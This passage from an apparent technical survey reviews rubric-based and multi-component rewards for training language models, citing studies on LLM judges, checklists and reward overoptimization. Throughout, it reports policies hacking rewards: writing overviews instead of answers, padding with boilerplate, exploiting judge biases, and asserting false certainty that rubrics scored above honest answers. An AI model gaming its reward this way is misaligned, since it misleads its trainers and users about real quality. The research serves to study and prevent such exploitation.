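| All-or-nothing support | 41.2% | 0.33 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| The same, plus detail and relevance | 30.8% | 0.42 | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Support, key points and relevance | 27.3% | 0.50 | 24.9 | 29.2% |

The strict reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the policy covered fewer of the key points and got worse at creative writing, a task with few facts to check. In early runs with another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answers became much shorter within a few steps, so the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. The reward in the last row sums the three components, so one unsupported sentence no longer cancels the credit for covering the question.

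These losses contrast with the original biographies, where the number of correct claims barely changed. The stricter standard is one possible reason, since a policy can avoid unsupported sentences by leaving out anything the documents don't spell out. The measures also differ. A biography can lose its most important correct claims while the number of correct claims stays the same.

A strict standard can also leave the policy with almost nothing to learn from. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested a pass-or-fail reward for medical answers, based on a list of criteria. Only 21 of 6,000 responses earned any reward, and some that met nearly all the criteria got 0. GRPO compared the responses in groups of six, so at least 979 of the 1,000 groups contained only zeros and gave no training signal. If a more lenient checker passed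 one response in five, 83% of groups of eight would contain both passes and failures.

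## Many narrow criteria scored by a language-model judge

In the pass-or-fail medical experiment, a response that met nearly all the criteria could still get 0. A more lenient design gives credit for each criterion that a response meets. Every prompt has its own list of criteria, called a *rubric* or checklist, and a general-purpose language model, the *judge*, decides which ones the response meets. These criteria are much narrower than the three error types that the 2023 experiment used for every question.

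### From a rubric to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Their method of scoring each criterion separately works as follows:

1. A language model (o3-mini or GPT-4o) reads the question and a reference answer, then writes a list of criteria. The lists average 7.5 items.
2. The same model labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers convert these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8.
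3. The policy writes a response, and the judge gives each criterion a 1 or a 0.
4. The reward is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

In symbols, with w_k as the weight of criterion k and c_k as the judge's verdict on it, the reward is

Σ_k w_k · c_k / Σ_k w_k

Here is an invented rubric for the earlier question of why the Moon always shows the same face to the Earth. The last column applies it to the earlier faulty answer, which gave the Moon's orbital period as 24 hours and ended with a remark about astronauts.

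| Criterion | Label | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the Moon turns on its axis once per orbit | Essential | 1.0 | 1 |
| Explains that the Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's spin | Important | 0.7 | 0 |
| Gives the length of an orbit as about 27 days | Optional | 0.3 | 0 |
| Avoids saying that the Moon does not rotate | Pitfall | 0.8 | 1 |

The reward is 1.8/2.8, or 0.64. Adding the missing explanation would raise it to 0.89. The remark about astronauts doesn't lower the reward, and the false figure lowers it no more than leaving the figure out would. The answer's first sentence alone would have earned 0.64.

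Rubrics are much easier to set up than error-type reward models. Wu and colleagues needed thousands of marked answers to train theirs, while adding a criterion to a rubric takes only one sentence. The policy usually receives a single reward at the end of the response, so it can't collect more by repeating a point. However, that reward also doesn't show which sentence was at fault. One judge normally applies all the criteria, so any bias it has can affect them all.

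### One overall rating against a sum

Gunjal and colleagues tried a second way of using the same rubrics, in which the judge read the whole list of criteria with their weights and gave the response one overall rating from 1 to 10. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. The medical test was 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The science test was GPQA Diamond, which has multiple-choice questions.

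| Reward | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| Overall rating, no rubric | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Overall rating, guided by the reference answer | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Sum of four general criteria, the same for every question | 24.7% | 34.9% |
| Sum, rubrics by o3-mini | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Sum, rubrics by GPT-4o | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Overall rating, rubrics by o3-mini | 31.1% | 38.6% |
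| Overall rating, rubrics by GPT-4o | 31.9% | 36.6% |

The overall rating beat the sum in all four comparisons. In medicine it led by 5.5 points with o3-mini's rubrics and by 2.2 points with GPT-4o's. In science it led by 5 to 6 points, but those scores are noisy, with standard deviations of 2 to 5 points across repeated tests.

The researchers think this is because a judge can balance the criteria for each question better than fixed weights can. The judge may also have lowered its rating for faults that the rubric didn't list, such as the false orbit length in the Moon example. The researchers did not test these explanations separately.

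It is also unclear how much the rubrics contributed. In medicine, a judge given the reference answer but no rubric did almost as well as the best rubric method. The rubrics were based on those reference answers, so much of their advantage over an unguided rating could come from the information in the answers rather than from dividing that information into criteria.

In another medical experiment, the researchers varied the rubrics but kept the overall rating. The four general criteria gave 29.0%, the essential criteria alone 35.6%, and the full rubrics 37.2%. Removing the weights gave 37.6% and removing the pitfalls gave 38.4%, so neither the weights nor the pitfalls seem to have helped. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfalls are hard to write because the writer must anticipate the policy's mistakes. Their instructions to the writing model may have added to the problem, because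 many pitfalls had to begin with "Does not mention", which makes them one more reward for including something.

### Checklists against trained reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote each checklist by listing the ways a response could fail, based on several responses of varying quality, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100.

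The same model then scored pairs of responses. For every item it produced 25 scores between 0 and 100, which the researchers averaged to reduce noise. Where code could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score. They used a weighted average over the items to choose the better response in each pair, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting pairs with DPO.

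For comparison, the researchers chose pairs with two trained reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, or with the same judge without a checklist. InFoBench and FollowBench test how well a model follows detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval (here adjusted for length) test its answers to general requests.

| Source of feedback | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
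| None (before training) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The checklist did best on detailed instructions, which it was built from, but Skywork did better on both general tests, so the paper's title is too broad.

The comparison with the unaided judge is more informative, because that judge received nearly the same prompt and also gave 25 scores. The policy improved on all four tests with the checklist and got worse on all four without it. The code checks account for only part of the difference, since the policy still reached 73.8 on FollowBench without them. This is good evidence for writing the criteria down, but it doesn't show that they should be scored separately, because the researchers did not ask the judge for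 one rating based on the whole checklist.

### Early exploits and a veto

In early runs, Viswanathan and colleagues found that the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They added a maximum-weight item to every checklist that required a direct answer, with no off-topic material and in a suitable tone. Like the relevance judge in the Meta experiment, this broad criterion was meant to keep the policy from exploiting the narrow ones.

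Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, ran into the same problem on a larger scale. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with more than 10,000 rubrics, and the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, especially in early stages that covered only a few skills. The researchers looked through responses with unusually high rewards, sorted the exploits into types, and wrote a "defence rubric" against them for the later stages.

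Their reward system also allows a veto, so failing a critical criterion such as this one can cancel the credit from all the others. A separate rule gives less extra credit for each further improvement on the same criterion.

Huang and colleagues say that the defence rubric prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer. The final model's average on seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following rose from 65.3 to 70.5. But they don't report results for the same training without the rubric, so its contribution is unknown. A rubric based on past exploits can't cover an exploit that the policy has not yet found.

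### Credit that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured exploitation during training with a *gold evaluator*, a stronger judge that is not used for training. Their gold evaluator was a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). They trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical or science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).

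Before training, the researchers compared both judges' verdicts on the policy's responses with the panel's majority vote. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10% of its medical verdicts and 20% of its science verdicts, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in about 5%. Gunjal and colleagues had also used GPT-4o-mini, so false credit may be another reason their summed scores performed poorly.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

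| Training judge | Subject | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These shares don't prove exploitation on their own, even though they are far above the judges' overall error rates. A noisy judge changes some verdicts at random, so many of its new credits will be mistakes. The share can also rise because real improvements become rarer. The rewards are clearer evidence, since GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising while the panel's improved much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving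 at the end.

The pattern was the same for larger policies. At both 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected credits in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe 53,447 false credits and grouped them into three kinds of mistake. The examples here apply them to the Moon rubric:

- **Part of a criterion counts as the whole (36%).** The answer mentions the Earth's gravity but doesn't say that it slowed the Moon's spin.
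- **The judge fills in what the answer leaves out (35%).** The answer says that the two periods match, and the judge assumes the explanation.
- **A related statement counts as the required one (29%).** The answer discusses tides in the Earth's oceans.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both models. A designer could reduce the first kind by splitting compound criteria, though the other two can occur with any criterion.

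Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when training should stop that doesn't require a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were without it. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas GPT-4o-mini's scores gave no sign that training should stop.

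### Faults that no criterion covers

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel of three models to compare the medical model trained with the stronger judge against the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4% when it didn't.

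On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The answers had become much longer and contained more false claims.

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on items that require a response to contain something, and less than 9% on items that require it to be correct or to avoid something. During training, the share of satisfied items rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. A policy can also satisfy some items by adding the same boilerplate to every answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of advice to consult a healthcare provider.

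The imbalance is a plausible cause, but the researchers did not train with rebalanced rubrics to test it. They ran each setting once and did not have people compare the answers. The panel agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but its overall preferences may still differ from theirs.

If the finding holds, it also weakens the evidence from Gunjal and colleagues. About three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is on items that reward answers for including particular content, so a policy could raise its HealthBench score while its answers got worse in other ways.

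Rubrics can reward dishonesty too. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes tests with questions that can't be answered from the available evidence. In one case, a response that asserted a probability of 0.0% scored 64 points higher than an honest one. An adversarial model wrote the false response, so the example shows a gap in the rubric but doesn't show that training would lead a policy to find it.

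### Repairing the rubric or the judge

False credit and missing criteria need different remedies. *CARE* (2026) describes a method that updates rubrics during training. It rewrites a criterion if the policy has found a loophole in it and adds a new one if the rubric doesn't cover the exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that repairs rubrics before training starts.

Other methods give the judge less room for error. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses code to check criteria where possible. For each remaining criterion, it shows the judge only the material needed to score it. It also normalises the scores separately before combining them, much as GDPO does. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied judges' biases directly in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a judge known biases, which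 let them identify when a policy began to exploit those biases.

Other evidence favours rubrics. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that rubric rewards substantially reduced overoptimization. They wrote their criteria to distinguish between responses that were already excellent, which is where a reward model's errors matter most late in training. Their result and that of Mahmoud and colleagues can both be right because the two groups built their rubrics differently.

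*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out randomly chosen criteria at every training step, so that the policy can't rely on any particular one. This does not remove a bias that affects the judge's verdicts on every criterion. To measure exploitation, the researchers had a stronger judge from another model family score the policy's responses every 20 steps. That judge used the same kind of rubric, so it could detect credit given wrongly but not faults that the rubric left out.

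## Is a narrow reward harder to exploit than an overall score?

Rubrics split a reward into many narrow questions, yet policies still exploited them, both through the judge's mistakes and through faults that no criterion covered. The argument that narrow rewards are harder to exploit has three premises:

1. People and models judge a narrow question more reliably than overall quality.
2. The more reliably a reward model judges, the harder it is to exploit.
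3. When several narrow reward models score the same answer, a policy that exploits one of them loses reward from the others.

Each premise holds only under certain conditions. A single narrow reward can be easy to exploit even if it judges its own question perfectly.

### Do narrow questions get more reliable answers?

DeepMind's raters agreed more about specific rules than about harm in general. The 2023 reward models for individual error types were also more accurate than the holistic one, though on different tasks.

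Even so, a set of narrow scores can be a poor guide to which answer is better. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models built on Gemma-2B, a small language model. One was trained on 40,000 overall preferences, and the other on HelpSteer2, a set of about 20,000 examples that people had rated for separate attributes such as correctness and verbosity. On RewardBench, the overall model scored 64.2, while the attribute model scored 55.8 when its attribute scores were averaged.

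The attribute model had less data, so this doesn't show that its questions were harder. But detailed ratings are scarcer than simple preferences, so a designer may have to choose between a narrow reward model with little data and an overall one with plenty.

### A reward that leaves out one quality

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can maximise an imperfect reward without any risk of making the policy worse. They call a training reward and the true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

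J_train(π) < J_train(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's average return. Moving from π to π′ would then look like progress but lower true quality. If no such pair exists, the training reward is *unhackable*.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans some rooms of a house, but the same arithmetic applies to answers. Suppose an answer can be accurate, complete and concise, and each quality is worth 1. The training reward covers accuracy and completeness but not concision.

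If a policy always writes the same kind of answer, this reward is unhackable. Switching to a kind with a higher reward gains at least 1 point for accuracy or completeness and loses at most 1 point for concision, so true quality can't fall.

A language model, however, writes different kinds of answer with different probabilities:

| Policy | Accurate | Complete | Concise | Average reward | Average true quality |
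|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 100% | 60% | 0% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Moving from A to B raises the reward by 0.1 and lowers true quality by 0.9. An even narrower reward, for accuracy alone, can favor the worse answer even when no probabilities are involved. An accurate answer that is incomplete and rambling gets a reward of 1 and has a true quality of 1, while an inaccurate answer that is complete and concise gets a reward of 0 and has a true quality of 2.

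Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the policy can be any stochastic policy, meaning one that chooses its actions with any probabilities, a reward is unhackable in only two cases. Either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant, so that it has no preference at all. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.)

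The simplest version of the proof uses mixtures, which are policies that pick at random between the best and the worst policy and then stick to that choice. Suppose some other policy has the same training reward as a mixture that picks the best policy 40% of the time, but the same true reward as a 60% mixture. A 50% mixture then scores higher than that policy on the training reward but lower on the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. To avoid this, each policy's equivalent mixture must be the same under both rewards, and then both rank all policies identically.

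Limiting the comparison to policies that earn nearly the highest reward, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help. The exception is a finite set of policies, such as the eight fixed kinds of answer in the example. If at least two policies in the set behave differently, there is always an unhackable reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the reward a designer chooses will be unhackable.

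The result rules out the idea that a narrow reward is safe because it measures less. But it applies equally to holistic rewards, since a learned overall score will also rank some policies wrongly, so it doesn't show which kind a policy will exploit sooner. Skalse and colleagues also stress that their definition is strict, since a reward can count as hackable because of policies that training would never reach.

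An earlier result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell bears more directly on omitted qualities. If a reward covers only some of the features that matter, maximising it can make true quality arbitrarily low. The proof assumes that each further improvement in a feature adds less value and requires a larger sacrifice in the others.

### Measuring how fast quality falls

To compare two rewards, researchers need to track true quality while the policy trains. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, their gold evaluator, as a stand-in for true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models. They then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold evaluator.

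They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well. One is for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, and the other is for reinforcement learning:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, α describes the early improvement in quality, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

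For example, with best-of-n, α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2 with a gain of 1 and returns to its starting level at d = 4. Halving β moves the peak to d = 4 and doubles the gain. A reward that is harder to exploit should therefore have a smaller β, while one that only gives better guidance at the start should have a larger α. The 2023 question-answering experiment could not distinguish a smaller β from a larger α.

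A comparison between a narrow reward and an overall score needs to use the same optimisation method for both, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does for a similar gain. The gold evaluator, which is used as the measure of true quality, can also be wrong. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), comparing average scores misses disagreements about the highest-scoring answers, which influence training most.

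### The closest tests so far

A fair test would train error-type reward models and an overall-score reward model on the same answers, train one policy against each kind, and track both policies' scores from the same gold evaluator. No published study seems to have done this. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked gold scores only for policies trained on rubrics, not for any trained on an overall score.

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing this in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*. They asked a language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as factuality, relevance and repetitiveness. They then fitted a simple regression that weighted these ratings, along with the answer's length, to predict which of two answers people preferred. They compared this with an ordinary preference model, trained to give one overall score. Both used the same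 data and the same 3-billion-parameter base model, Flan-T5-XL.

The researchers relabelled the data with a gold model and used each preference model to pick the best of up to 256 answers. The table shows the rank correlation between the average scores from the preference model and the gold model as the number of answers increased, where 1 is perfect agreement. It also shows how often Claude 2 preferred the best of 16 answers to a randomly chosen one, in a separate test on the original human preferences.

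| Preference model | Agreement with gold, assistant chats | Agreement with gold, Reddit posts | Win rate, assistant chats | Win rate, Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Weighted features | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |

On the Reddit posts, a higher overall score barely predicted whether the gold score had risen. The feature model was a much more reliable predictor, which is the best direct evidence for splitting a reward.

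Another test by Go and colleagues weakens that evidence. When they kept only one feature, a general question about how helpful the answer was, the win rate on assistant chats was 70.7%. Most of the improvement over the ordinary preference model therefore came from asking a general language model for a rating instead of training a scorer on a small dataset. The other features added 3.5 points, about the size of the standard error. They did not report how well the single question agreed with the gold model, so splitting the judgement may have contributed little to that agreement too.

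The features also included helpfulness, so the reward wasn't purely narrow. Picking the best of 256 answers involves no policy training and corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 4.5. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a similar model whose features were found automatically. It performed about as well as the original with the same number of features and better with more, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a lucky choice of questions.

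Zhang and colleagues compared an overall reward model with the average of an overall model and a separate attribute model, using prompts unlike those in the reward models' training data. When they trained policies with PPO against the average, the gold score rose steadily. But with best-of-n, the average did worse than the overall model alone, which they explain by the weakness of the attribute model.

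The researchers' own method trains one network to predict both overall preferences and attribute ratings. It had the best gold scores in both tests, but the policy did about as well with the network's overall score alone as with an average of the overall and attribute scores. The detailed ratings seem to have helped by improving what the network learned, and the policy didn't need a separate reward for each attribute. In these experiments, the researchers used only attribute-rated examples that also appeared in the preference data, so the extra information came from the ratings and not from new text.

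### Does accuracy protect a reward model?

Gao and colleagues tested reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters and found that better ones were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every size, so the larger models' advantage came from a smaller β. More training data also helped once a reward model had about 2,000 comparisons. They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal prediction error were equally robust, whatever their size.

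The finding by Chen and colleagues that moderately accurate reward models gave the best policies points the other way. Their reward models for QA-FEEDBACK, the 2023 dataset, came from different stages of training, so some were much more accurate than others:

| Reward model | Training steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2–2,852 | 49–69% |
| Factuality | 2–1,256 | 64–77% |
| Completeness | 30–5,730 | 44–70% |

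The researchers used these reward models to train T5 policies of three sizes with PPO, then scored each policy with a separate evaluator for the same quality. They suggest that policies overfit to the most accurate reward models.

The evaluators are a weak basis for this conclusion. They were only 70 to 78% accurate, hardly better than the best reward models being tested. Their accuracies exactly match those of the 2023 reward models, which suggests that they were the same models. An evaluator that makes the same mistakes as a reward model can't detect when a policy exploits those mistakes.

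The paradox is more likely due to chance, because the researchers selected the best results from many combinations of reward model and training length. Shared mistakes don't easily explain it, because they should favour the reward models that most resemble the evaluators, and those reward models are presumably the most accurate.

Each evaluator also measured only the quality its policy was trained on. A policy trained for relevance could score well by writing very little, as the removal experiments in 2023 suggest. The successful reward models also had little in common. The best one for relevance gave higher rewards than the most accurate one, while the best one for completeness gave lower rewards. The experiment shows that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set may not predict which one produces the best policy, but it is weak evidence that accuracy makes policies worse.

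A better explanation for the weak connection is that some mistakes matter much more than others. Random errors alone would slow progress without reversing it. Gao and colleagues calculate that if the errors and true quality are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, true quality rises by half a point for each extra point of reward. The falls in quality they observed must therefore have come from some other kind of error.

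Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which errors affect training:

| Error in the reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A poor answer scores higher than the best answer | Can cause reward hacking |
| A poor answer that the policy often writes gets a middling score | Can make training stall |
| An answer gets a wrong score, but one below the policy's average | Usually harmless |
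| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Usually harmless |
| A mediocre answer that the policy often writes gets a low score | Can speed up training |

The last row follows from how policies learn. Training can reinforce only the answers a policy produces, so a common, mediocre answer can gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one. In a simulation, the best answer earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre answer was more common at the start, the policy concentrated on it and stalled. When the mediocre answer was wrongly scored −1, the policy moved directly to the best answer.

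The proofs use a simplified policy with a single prompt. The guarantee for rare answers also weakens as training continues, because an answer must be exponentially rarer to stay harmless for longer.

Shang and colleagues then trained four language models against 13 reward models and measured the gains with another reward model, which served as the gold evaluator. An adjusted measure of accuracy, which ignores some harmless errors, usually predicted these gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

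This is a problem for the second premise, because a narrow reward model can be perfectly accurate on its own criterion and still make the worst kind of error about overall quality. For example, a reward model that caught every factual error would not stop a policy from padding biographies with true but irrelevant facts.

Partial credit for narrow goals can also stop a policy from learning harder ones. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one was much easier from the start, giving half a point for each could teach the policy only the easier one, while giving credit only for following both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, either reward tended to work. Exceptions included cases where the policy learned both with partial credit but failed without it.

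### When several evaluators help

If evaluators make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them out. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much this helps when J judges assess the same quality. If their errors have equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

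A panel of J judges whose errors have correlation ρ is therefore equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. Four judges count as four if their errors are uncorrelated, but only 1.6 if the correlation is 0.5. In one test with real reward models, four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. At the correlation in that test, a hundred would be equivalent to only about 1.8.

Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. If every judge adds a point for a confident tone, the scores look the same as they would if confident answers were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases. Detecting a shared error requires either further assumptions or outside evidence, such as the result of a program that checks the final answer.

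They also had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the five judges' scores led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The evidence that averaging reduced inflated scores was clearer. The panel still picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges reliably beat a plain average. A very small model wrote the answers, so the figures may not apply to stronger models.

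Because each reward model scores a different type of error, the models may share fewer mistakes than models that all score the same quality. They can still share some if they are built from the same materials. The three models from 2023, for example, had the same base network and annotators.

Reward components that measure different things can provide a stronger check. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to interpret searches on a gaming platform. One relied mainly on a single reward for the final search results, and the other added rewards for the intermediate steps. The model trained mainly on the single reward scored higher on that reward, 0.732 against 0.715, but was worse at ranking the games users were looking for.

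Research on image generation gives more evidence about which components are a useful check. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately four reward models predicted human preferences. They then trained an image generator against only the least accurate one, CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches its description.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Change in score after 400 steps |
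|---|---|---|
| CLIP (used in training) | 60.3% | +7.3% |
| HPS | 72.9% | −2.8% |
| ICT | 87.6% | +6.2% |
| HP | 88.5% | −4.4% |

The two human-preference scores fell, so adding either to the reward would have discouraged the change. The ICT score rose, even though ICT was almost as accurate as HP, because it also measures how well the image matches the text. A component's accuracy therefore matters less here than whether it measures the quality that the policy is losing. The preference scores were also slow to show the problem, since neither had fallen by even 0.1% after 200 steps, when CLIP had already risen by 3.4%.

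Ba and colleagues report that weak reward models are the most prone to exploitation. To counter this, they use a vision-language model to detect early signs of damage, remove the reward model responsible and return to an earlier version of the generator. This suggests that adding a weak reward model can create a new exploit instead of closing an old one. The accuracy figures may overstate how well ICT performs, since the same group introduced both ICT and one of the two test datasets.

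*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares narrow and broad rewards more directly, though only by inspecting the images. GenEval, a narrow reward, checks whether a picture contains what the prompt specified. A generator trained on it soon produced the right objects with simplified or missing backgrounds. Training on rewards for overall human preference led instead to repetitive styles and colours. The researchers found that the damage was typically more severe with checkable rewards such as GenEval, the opposite of what we would expect if narrow rewards were harder to exploit.

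Training on GenEval and a human-preference reward together preserved the objects and produced richer scenes. It also delayed the exploitation and made it milder, but with enough training the generator could still come to rely mostly on shortcuts. A KL penalty only slowed the exploitation. At similar rewards, generators trained with and without the penalty had similar faults, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for text.

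Even a component that detects the right fault may not prevent it, because the policy can make up the lost reward from other components in the sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this problem in rubrics, where a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. It tests an alternative that gives credit for a group of criteria only if the response meets all of them. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023 using constrained training to stop the policy from gaining by pushing any component past a set threshold. However, Zhang and colleagues warn that constrained methods are often unstable because they are sensitive to their settings.
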